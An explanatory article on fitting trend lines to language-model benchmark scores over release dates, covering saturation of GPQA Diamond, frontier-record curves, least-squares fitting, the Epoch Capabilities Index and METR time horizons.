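# Fitting trends to language-model benchmark scores over time

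## What a chart of scores against release dates shows

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers give to many language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to compare them. A model's benchmark score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Developers release new models every few weeks, and later ones tend to score higher, so people who follow the field plot each score against the model's release date and draw a line or curve through the points. They use it to estimate how fast models are improving, and sometimes extend it to see how well models might score in a year or two.

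Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, publishes many such charts. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI agents can do, plots the length of the tasks that the best models complete half the time. It found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Academic groups fit similar curves, and commentators reuse work from all these sources.

### A test, its floor and its ceiling

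GPQA Diamond is a convenient example because many models have a score on it. It has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four possible answers. MLCommons' *GPQA Diamond*, an entry in a catalogue of scientific benchmarks, dates the test to November 2023. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell the states apart. The test's makers kept a question for the Diamond set only if expert checkers got it right and at most one in three non-experts did, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from a company that tests models.

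A model that picked answers at random would score about 25% on this test, but some models have scored lower. Epoch AI, which runs most models through the test 16 times and averages the results, recorded 15% for Yi-34B-Chat and 13% for open-mistral-7b. These models often answered in the wrong format, and the scoring program gives no marks for such answers. Scores also depend on the tester's choices. For the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the developer reported 65%, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the gap to differences in settings.

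The ceiling is the highest score the test allows, nominally 100%. But if a few questions have a wrong answer key or no clear answer, even a model that knows all the science will lose marks on them. Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, reports a top score of 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The ceiling is therefore unlikely to be much below 96%, unless models have memorised faulty answers. Tests that do not use percentages have limits too. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

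A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Vals AI's list has 138 scores, from 27.02% to 95.45%, and the top ten lie within 2.3 points, or four or five questions. Vals AI has stopped running the test on new models for this reason, and Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) also calls it "clearly saturated".

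Once a benchmark is saturated, a chart of its scores can hide further progress. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, scores 95.45% on the Vals AI list, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, scores 95.20%. This benchmark alone therefore shows no progress after February. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks and that has no maximum, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 161.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.6.

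### Every model, the average model, the best so far

The horizontal position of a point is the model's release date, the day it became publicly available. Sources sometimes disagree about that day, so analysts need a rule for choosing one. For example, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) uses the earlier of the date in Artificial Analysis's records and the first week in which the model had users on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

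The table below pairs eleven scores from the Vals AI list with release dates from Epoch AI's data. They were hand-picked to illustrate how scores vary with release date.

| Model | Release date | Score (%) | Best so far in this table (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 50.25 | 50.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 22 October 2024 | 37.88 | 50.25 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 73.23 | 73.23 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 April 2025 | 46.97 | 73.23 |
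| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 84.09 | 84.09 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 88.13 | 88.13 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 85.61 | 88.13 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 91.67 | 91.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 95.45 | 95.45 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 34.85 | 95.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 95.20 | 95.45 |

A chart of every model mainly shows how widely scores vary, even among models released at about the same time, so a recent model does not necessarily score high. Llama 4 Scout and o3, for example, came out eleven days apart and differ by 37 points.

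The average score, which indicates typical performance, rises from 53.8% for the 2024 models in this table to 79.3% for the 2025 models, then falls to 75.2% for the 2026 models, even though the best score keeps rising. The fall is due to Mistral Medium 3.5, whose score of 34.85% looks suspicious. Its ECI of 142.5 is almost the same as that of Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 69% and 75% in its two modes on the Vals AI list. A problem with the answer format or another part of the test run seems a likelier explanation than weak scientific knowledge.

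Even when the scores are sound, their average depends on which models developers release. On 18 September 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of its Qwen2.5-Coder model, with ECI values from 87 to 119, within a week of OpenAI's release of o1-mini, which has an ECI of 137. The six small models made that month's average much lower, although better models were still available.

The best score to date, or frontier, shows what is possible at each date. It is the highest score that any model released by then has reached, and a model that beats every earlier one is a record. Weak releases don't change the frontier, which is a large part of its appeal. But a single score that is too high by luck or error raises the frontier and keeps it there until a model scores higher. Many charts show both individual scores and the frontier. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) plots individual model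 scores on five benchmarks as faint markers and the running best as bold ones.

A finding about models in general may not hold for those at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model, accounted for 32% of the difference in scores across all 809 models and 80–90% at the frontier. The frontier figure is less certain, since it comes from breaking down the scores of single top models, one early (Llama 2 70B) and one late (GPT-4.5), but the gap is wide enough to justify treating the two groups separately.

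### Fitting a line

A fitted trend is a formula with a few adjustable numbers in it. Fitting means choosing those numbers so that the curve passes close to the points. For a straight line the formula is

score = a + b × t

where t is the time in years, a is the height of the line at the start, and b is the slope, the number of points the line gains per year.

Suppose four invented models came out a year apart and scored 30, 44, 48 and 62. No straight line goes through all four. For any line, each model has a residual, which is its actual score minus the height of the line on its release date. The usual way to choose a line is least squares, which picks the a and b that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. Squaring stops residuals above and below the line from cancelling out. It also gives large residuals more weight, so one of 6 points adds as much to the sum as four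 of 3 points.

To find the best slope, we multiply each model's distance from the average date (1.5 years) by its distance from the average score (46). The products are 24, 1, 1 and 24, which add up to 50. The squared distances from the average date add up to 5, so the slope is 50 / 5 = 10 points a year. The line has to pass through the average date and score, so a is 46 − 10 × 1.5 = 31.

| t (years) | Score | Line: 31 + 10t | Residual | Squared residual |
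|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 31 | −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 44 | 41 | +3 | 9 |
| 2 | 48 | 51 | −3 | 9 |
| 3 | 62 | 61 | +1 | 1 |

The squares total 20 for the least-squares line. Someone fitting a line by eye might join the first point to the last, which gives a slope of 10.7 and a total of about 22, slightly worse by this rule. In a short series, a single model at the end can change the slope considerably. If the last model had scored 72 instead of 62, the least-squares slope would have been 13.

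Curves can be fitted the same way as straight lines. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight formulas, all fitted by least squares, ranging from a straight line to a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date.

### Why the date

Models improve because developers use more computing power, more data and better methods, so a chart of scores against training compute would come closer to showing a cause than a chart against release dates. But compute figures are hard to get. Mertens and colleagues calculated compute as six times the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts or dataset sizes for several of their largest systems, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026). Wan, Klyman and colleagues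 (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, graded 13 companies on openness and found training compute among the subjects on which they revealed least. AI21 Labs, one of the 13, published its compute figure in 2024 but not in 2025.

Stanford HAI points out that outsiders can estimate compute, but an estimate is a less reliable basis for a trend curve than a release date that anyone can look up. Leaving out the companies that don't disclose their compute would exclude many of the best models.

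Release date also tracks capability well. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between release date and capability across 757 models, where 1 would mean that every later model was more capable than every earlier one. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), a curve based on release date accounts for only about half of the variation in the main factor behind models' benchmark scores, so models of the same age still differ considerably. The two results are compatible because the studies used different models and different statistics.

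### Describing, comparing and forecasting

People use the same fitted line to describe the past, to compare two periods and to forecast, and each use requires more from the data than the one before. Epoch AI's September 2026 ECI chart does all three.

On the chart, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. That figure is the slope of a line fitted to 13 record-setting models. It is a sound summary of those models if their scores and dates are correct and the line stays reasonably close to the points, regardless of how later models score.

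By comparison, the frontier for non-reasoning models rose by only 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. This comparison requires estimating two slopes, and the second is fitted to ten records. A point also has to represent the same amount of progress in both periods. GPQA Diamond would not meet this condition, because its ceiling flattens scores in the later period whatever the models can do. The analyst also has to decide where to divide the data, and could choose a division that favors a particular conclusion. Epoch AI sorted models by type, using a short list of early reasoning models and counting every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its two periods overlap by several months.

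It helps to check whether other measures show the same change. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures. A single straight line best fitted the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. That index had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change of pace.

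The forecast puts the ECI trend at about 170 on 1 January 2027. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166.2 to 176.4, a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. The interval allows for errors in the scores and for the scatter of models around the line, but it assumes that the line won't change direction, which is the most important assumption in a forecast. That assumption can fail even if nothing new happens in the field. The line through the invented models rises 10 points a year and would pass 100%, the highest possible score, in the seventh year.

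The ECI has no maximum score, but its trend has already changed once. Extending the trend line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives a best score of about 144. Claude Fable 5, released that month, scored 162.5.

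## Preparing the scores, the scale and the dates

Fitting a trend requires a table with one score and one release date for each model. But a model may have several published scores on one test, because testers used different versions of the test or ran the model in different ways, and no score on another. The analyst has to decide which test version, model settings and dates to use, and how many missing scores to accept. These decisions affect the slope of the fitted trend.

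### Test versions

Benchmark makers often fix faulty questions, add tasks or change the rules after the first release. Epoch AI, for example, made large corrections to FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that it runs. The problems fall into tiers 1–3 and a harder tier 4. Epoch AI at first rechecked a random sample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Version 2 came out on 12 June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, so 42% of the first version was corrected or removed.

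Even version 1 changed over time. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on text per problem tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it, but it reran only some recent strong models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also lists repairs to two tier 4 problems in January 2026, which together could add four points to a model's score. A chart of version 1 scores may therefore compare older models tested under the lower limit with newer ones tested under the higher limit, and part of the rise may come from that change.

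METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is just as sensitive to the set of tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged METR's set from 170 tasks to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Over the 640 days between the two models' releases, the horizon doubled every 159 days by the old scores and every 109 days by the new ones. Pairing GPT-4's old score with GPT-5's new one gives 138 days, which is wrong for both sets of tasks.

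Changing the tasks shortened METR's estimated doubling time across all models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

The simplest rule is to use one version of the benchmark throughout, but that isn't always possible. METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so it kept their old values in its long-term trend, where the doubling time stayed at about seven months. An analyst who combines versions like this should also report the trend without the models that have only old scores.

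The task set has since changed again. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published in November 2026. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

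### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

A score of 70% means different things on a test where guessing earns 25% and on one where it earns nothing. To put such tests on a common footing, analysts rescale each score so that guessing counts as 0 and the best possible result counts as 1:

corrected score = (s − g) / (m − g)

Here s is the raw score, g is the score from guessing and m is the ceiling. If guessing scores 25%, the ceiling is 95% and a model scores 70%, the corrected score is (70 − 25) / (95 − 25) = 45 / 70, or 64%.

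The correction also stretches the scale. In this example each raw point becomes 1.43 corrected points, so a slope from corrected scores isn't comparable with one from raw scores. Models that do worse than guessing get negative values, which Epoch AI replaces with 0.1%.

An error in the ceiling changes the rescaled scores of the best models most. With guessing still at 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes 21% if the ceiling is 95% and 20% if it is 100%. A raw score of 90% becomes 93% with the lower ceiling and 87% with the higher one.

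Epoch AI estimates that 43% of the problems in tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath version 1 are faulty, and 40% of those in tier 4. Models must submit each answer as a short program, so guessing adds almost nothing to their scores, and the ceilings are 57% and 60%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had raw scores of 38% and 19%, which become 67% and 32% when divided by these ceilings. The same division widens the margins of error from 3 points to about 5 in tiers 1–3 and from 6 points to 10 in tier 4. Under the early estimate that 1 problem in 20 was faulty, the corrected score for tiers 1–3 would have been only 40%.

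This calculation assumes that models earn nothing on faulty problems. That is plausible when the answer key is wrong. On one public FrontierMath problem, several models correctly solved the problem as stated, but the statement contained a mistake. If some faults were harmless and models still earned the marks, the corrected scores are too high. Running the models again on the repaired test avoids the assumption, and where a model has results on both versions, Epoch AI uses only those from the repaired test.

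### Model settings and elicitation

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a model's best score. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) measured how much it can affect scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. They gave each model a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems with this setup, while the best public entry known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

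According to Pimpale and colleagues, the top setups typically allow more computing time and use knowledge of the test, for example by having separate prompts for finding the bug and for writing test cases. The 29-point gap is larger than many differences between models. If a chart shows early models in a simple setup and later ones in the best available setup, its slope reflects progress in setups as well as in models.

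There are two reasonable ways to handle differences in setup. Running every model in the same setup makes the comparison cleaner but understates what people could do with the models. Taking the best public result for each model comes closer to what was possible at the time, but the setup then varies from model to model. Pimpale and colleagues made two forecasts, one fitted only to results from their simple setup and the other to those results combined with public ones.

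Before a full evaluation, METR tries out a new model on a small set of practice tasks and adapts the setup to fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. Scores still depend somewhat on the setup. When METR ran five models on the same tasks in its old and new testing software, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old software.

Users can often set how long a reasoning model thinks, so analysts must also decide how to handle scores from different settings. For each benchmark in the ECI, Epoch AI takes a model's highest score across settings. A model's ECI may therefore combine a mathematics score from one setting with a coding score from another. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a rival version of the index, treats the same model at different levels of thinking effort as separate models.

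Taking the maximum also favors lucky results. If a model were equally good in five settings and each result had a standard error of 3 points, the highest would on average be about 3.5 points too high. This inflates the scores of models tested in many settings relative to those with a single result.

Technical failures, by contrast, can lower scores. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on tier 4 of FrontierMath, network or server errors interrupted 8 of the 48 problems, and interrupted problems generally counted as wrong. The recorded score was 2%, or one problem. Had the model also solved all eight interrupted problems, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40, but the possible error is large enough that an analyst should read the notes on a surprisingly low score before using it.

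### Dates and missing scores

A wrong date moves a point sideways and affects the trend by roughly the size of the error times the slope. For example, Epoch AI's December 2025 data give 9 April 2025 as the date of the first Gemini 2.5 Pro, while its September 2026 table gives 31 March 2025. At 14 ECI points a year, this nine-day difference amounts to about a third of a point, which hardly matters.

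Larger errors tend to come from confusing versions of a model. Epoch AI's December data lists Gemini 1.5 Pro once, dated 24 May 2024, with an ECI of 132.3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out four weeks later with an ECI of 130, so it is not a record in that file. The September table lists two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one from May with 127.2 and one from September with 132.7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a record in that table, although its score and date are the same as in the December data.

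The newer table also has at least one doubtful date. It lists "GPT-4 Turbo (Nov 2023)" under 25 January 2024, but the METR results in Epoch AI's December file give 6 November 2023 for that version. The discrepancy does not affect the frontier, because the model scored slightly below the original GPT-4.

Missing scores are harder to repair than wrong dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, used 179 models and 38 benchmarks but had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, or 19%. Averaging each model's available scores would be misleading, because a model tested only on easy benchmarks would look better than one tested only on hard benchmarks.

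The gaps also aren't random, because developers may publish only the results that make their models look good. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which report scores whether good or bad.

A common solution is to require a minimum number of scores. Epoch AI includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its corrected scores lie between 10% and 90%. A score of 1% or 99% gives little information about how weak or strong a model is, so four such scores would not be enough to estimate its ability. If a model meets the requirement, Epoch AI keeps all its scores, including the extreme ones.

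The rule can remove the newest and oldest models from a trend. A new model may be missing until testers have run it on enough benchmarks, and Epoch AI leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores. For its December 2025 analysis, Epoch AI included these older models if they had at least three scores. The existing ranking barely changed. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most, from 97th place to 102nd.

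### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI links many benchmarks of different difficulty, so that a new test can replace an old one when it is saturated. Epoch AI compares the method to chess, where players and puzzles can be rated on the same scale.

Each model has one number for its capability, C, which is its ECI. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale, and a slope, α. The expected score is a logistic function of the difference between capability and difficulty:

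expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. It approaches 100% as C rises above D and 0% as C falls below D. The slope determines how quickly the score changes. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, raising a model's ECI from 140 to 150 raises its expected score from 39% to 59%. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, the same change raises it from 25% to 72%. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ECI is near its difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range.

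The method can compare models that never took the same test if another model links them. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 90% on the easy test and 50% on a hard one, and model C scores 90% on the hard one. Both tests have a slope of 0.1. A score of 50% puts a model level with the test's difficulty, and a score of 90% puts it 22 points above, because ln(0.9 / 0.1) / 0.1 ≈ 22. B is therefore 22 points above A, and C is 22 points above B, which puts C 44 points above A.

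In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the method has to estimate them together with the capabilities and difficulties, from scores that don't fit the model exactly. Ho and colleagues used least squares with a small penalty on extreme values. Epoch AI now uses a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each capability, difficulty and slope. It allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less variation in scores near 0% or 100%. Neither method uses release dates, so any smooth rise in the index over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption in the method.

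The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the expected scores unchanged, because the differences between capability and difficulty stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes also leaves the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

The paper used a different scale, on which GPT-4 scored 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, are 0.84 units apart on that scale and 20 points apart on the ECI scale, so one unit is about 24 ECI points. GPT-4's score converts to 125, close to the 126.2 in the September 2026 table.

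The anchors also need checking. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the upper anchor at launch as GPT-5 at medium effort, but the December 2025 data list "GPT-5 (high)" at 150. If the two settings differ in ability, the size of one point on the scale changed.

The index still depends on tests hard enough to separate the best models. Ho and colleagues suspect that it overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The index's largest simplification is that it describes each model with one number. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its estimated capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. The choice of benchmarks therefore affects the ranking, and splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly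 double its weight. Researchers also disagree about what one ECI point means.

### How the time horizon works

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. For most tasks, METR pays people with relevant experience to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives unusually long times less influence than an ordinary average would. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a separate logistic curve for each model, with the logarithm of the task length on the horizontal axis:

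chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task of length h. If a model has a two-hour horizon and a β of 0.7, its expected success rate is 67% on one-hour tasks, 33% on four-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it has an 80% chance of success, is about 30 minutes.

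The formula has the same shape as the one for the ECI, but human working time replaces the estimated difficulty, which makes the result easier to interpret. The 50% success rate at length h is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

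Long horizons are hard to measure because the set has few long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five, and the rest rely on estimates. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model succeeds on nearly every task, there are few failures to help locate the point where its curve crosses 50%.

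### Elo ratings and principal components

Elo ratings, which come from chess, are another way to avoid the ceiling. Chatbot Arena, a public website, shows people answers from two models and computes ratings from which answers they prefer. In the usual convention, a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of their comparisons. The scale has no maximum, so it doesn't saturate. But a rating has meaning only relative to the other models in the pool, and it measures what people prefer, which may differ from what is correct. Epoch AI leaves Elo-style results out of the ECI because its method needs scores between 0 and 1.

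The first principal component is a sum of a model's benchmark scores, weighted to spread the models out as much as possible. It captures about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, according to earlier research that Pimpale and colleagues cite. Calculating it requires a full table of scores, and it saturates when all the benchmarks in it do. In their test on 38 models, it predicted scores on other benchmarks slightly better than Elo did, with a typical error of 7 percentage points compared with 8. They still chose Elo for their forecasts because more of the leading models had an Elo rating.

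### Revisions and the September 2026 table

Scores on these composite scales can change long after a model's release. Epoch AI estimates all the ECI values together, so new results for one model can shift the values of others. The table below compares Epoch AI's data from December 2025 and September 2026.

| Model | ECI, December 2025 | ECI, September 2026 | Change | 90% interval, September 2026 |
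|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 | 151.28–155.05 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 | 151.68–155.05 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 | 145.97–151.30 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 | 120.78–130.06 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 | 117.28–125.56 |
| Cerebras-GPT-13B | 72.92 | 82.27 | +9.35 | 68.15–90.95 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.73 | 62.85 | +11.12 | 46.74–77.69 |

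Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in December and a quarter of a point behind by September. Their intervals overlap almost completely, so neither ranking was reliable. In this table, the leading models' scores changed by about a point, while two of the weakest models' scores changed by around ten. Revisions can therefore change a trend fitted to all models more than one fitted only to frontier models. Anyone who may want to repeat an analysis should keep the original file, because downloading the index again may produce different numbers.

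METR's values change too. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so even the January figures from *Time Horizon 1.1* are out of date.

The September 2026 table is useful for trying out different ways of fitting a trend. Epoch AI took the data from the index on 1 September. The table covers about 200 models, from Meta's first LLaMA models in February 2023 to releases on 13 August 2026. It gives each model's developer, release date, ECI and 90% interval, and marks the records that Epoch AI used for its two frontier trends.

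Each interval in the table describes a model's position relative to two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, whose values Epoch AI fixed. The anchors therefore have no intervals, although their true abilities are no better known than those of similar models. GPT-5.1, which scores close to the upper anchor, has an interval 2.3 points wide, while Claude Fable 5 has one 6.4 points wide. Weighting points by their precision, a common way to fit a line, would give the two anchors infinite weight. Epoch AI instead weights all the records equally and repeats the fit on 500 re-estimated versions of the index, so the uncertainty in the slope reflects the uncertainty in the scores.

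## Building the curve of the best model to date

With one score and one release date per model, the frontier is easy to compute for any date t:

frontier(t) = the largest sᵢ among all models with tᵢ ≤ t

Here sᵢ is the score of model i and tᵢ is its release date. Pimpale and colleagues forecast this curve rather than the average model because the best model determines what work AI can automate, and because new risks are most likely to appear there first. The algorithm has four steps:

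1. Sort the models by release date.
2. If several models came out on the same day, keep only the one with the highest score.
3. Mark the first model as a record and store its score as the best so far.
4. Go through the other models in order. If a score is strictly higher than the best so far, mark that model as a record and store its score. Otherwise change nothing.

The second step is needed because companies often release several models together. On 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, with an ECI of 158.67, and GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161.71. Both beat the previous best score of 158.55. Without the second step, a program counts two records if it reads GPT-5.5 first but only one if it reads GPT-5.5 Pro first. Four other pairs in the September 2026 ECI table cause the same problem, so the total could range from 18 to 23 records depending on how the file is sorted.

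Pimpale and colleagues use a looser rule, under which a model is on the frontier unless an earlier model scored higher. That rule would keep both models in all five pairs. It would also keep a model that only ties the best score so far, and ties can easily happen on a test with few questions.

### From 206 models to 18 records

The September table lists 206 models from GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, to Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. The algorithm marks 18 of them as records. These are the first eight:

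| Record | Release date | ECI | Jump | Days in the lead | Other models released during the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 126.19 | – | 352 | 54 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 126.51 | 0.32 | 40 | 3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 127.61 | 1.10 | 34 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.80 | 1.19 | 38 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 130.00 | 1.20 | 84 | 9 |
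| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.64 | 6.64 | 96 | 21 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 | 104 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 | 16 | 6 |

The other ten are o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. OpenAI made 13 of the 18 record-setting models, Anthropic three and Google two, so the shape of the curve depends heavily on one company's release schedule.

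Epoch AI marks 23 records in the same table because it runs the algorithm separately for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Five of the ten non-reasoning models it marks as records, including GPT-4.5, scored lower than a reasoning model that was already available.

The curve can't fall, so we can't learn anything from the fact that it never has. It also leaves out 188 of the 206 models (91%). A curve for a single benchmark has even fewer points. Krakauer had 39 models, some of them missing scores on some tests, and the curves for five benchmarks had seven to ten points each.

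Some records would appear even if models weren't improving. *Record occurrence and record values in daily and monthly temperatures*, a 2012 study of weather records, states that if values arrive in random order with no trend, the nth value is a record with probability 1/n, because each of the first n is equally likely to be the highest. For 206 models, the expected number of records is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/206, or about 5.9.

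By this rule, the first 103 models should produce 5.2 records and the other 103 should produce 0.7. They actually produced 6 and 12. The first count is close to chance mainly because the list starts with GPT-4, which was unusually strong for its time. The second is very hard to explain without a rising trend.

### Late results can change old records

A new result for an old model can change the frontier from that model's release date onwards. For example, GPT-5-Codex came out on 15 September 2025 but has no ECI in the September 2026 table. If testers later gave it an ECI of 151, it would set a new record on its release date. GPT-5 would then have held the record for 39 days instead of 61, and GPT-5 Pro, with an ECI of 150.29, would no longer have set one.

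Re-estimating the index can have the same effect. According to the news site ProPakistani, Epoch AI announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had taken the lead with 161 points, one more than GPT-5.5 Pro. But in the data Epoch AI used to study how long models stay in the lead, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.29 points and Claude Fable 5 has 161.00, so the latter doesn't set a record. In the September table, Claude Fable 5 sets a record again, by 0.77 points.

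Changes like this are likely whenever the margin is small. Four of the 17 jumps between records in the September table are smaller than one point, while most of the 90% intervals are between two and nine points wide. Epoch AI counts any increase as a new record and notes that some leads would be longer if it required the increase to be statistically significant. A simple check is to require a model to beat the last record by at least one point, which leaves 14 records and lengthens GPT-4's lead to 392 days.

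### Why a flat step is weak evidence of a halt

GPT-4 led for almost a year. o1 had the next longest lead, a little over three months, and the median lead was seven weeks. On a chart of the frontier, progress seems to stop between March 2023 and February 2024.

Other developers were catching up during that time. In February 2023, the best model in the table was Meta's LLaMA-65B, with an ECI of 109.7. By August, Anthropic's Claude Instant had reached 121.1. The frontier doesn't show this 11-point rise, because both models scored below GPT-4.

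A model can also lead for a long time because it started well above the trend. If it comes out d points above a trend that rises by r points a year, the trend takes d/r years to catch up. GPT-4 was about 3 points above the line that Epoch AI later fitted to non-reasoning records. That line rises by 6 points a year, so GPT-4 would be expected to lead for about six months even if progress did not slow. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, the same head start would last 11 weeks.

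GPT-4 stayed ahead for longer than six months partly because Claude 3 Opus, the model that overtook it, was almost 3 points below the line. A steady trend with some scatter can therefore produce a flat year. A real pause followed by a recovery can too, and the frontier alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

The length of the step is uncertain too. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo scored 125.98, 0.21 points less than GPT-4. The table gives its release date as 25 January 2024, so if it had scored slightly higher, GPT-4's lead would have ended after 317 days. If Claude 3 Opus had scored half a point lower, the lead would have lasted 392 days. Both differences are small compared with GPT-4's 90% interval, which is 9.3 points wide.

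The September table ends with another flat step. Twenty models came out between Claude Fable 5's release and 13 August 2026, and none beat its score, although Claude Opus 5 came within a point. Later models did beat it, and Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166.

A flat step is better evidence that progress has halted if it lasts much longer than earlier ones and if strong new models from several developers score clearly below the earlier trend. Scoring below the last record isn't enough, because that record may have been unusually high.

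### Why the highest score is usually too high

A model's score depends partly on luck, such as which questions happen to be in the test. The highest of several scores tends to come from a model that was lucky, so the curve of best scores is too high on average, even if each score is unbiased.

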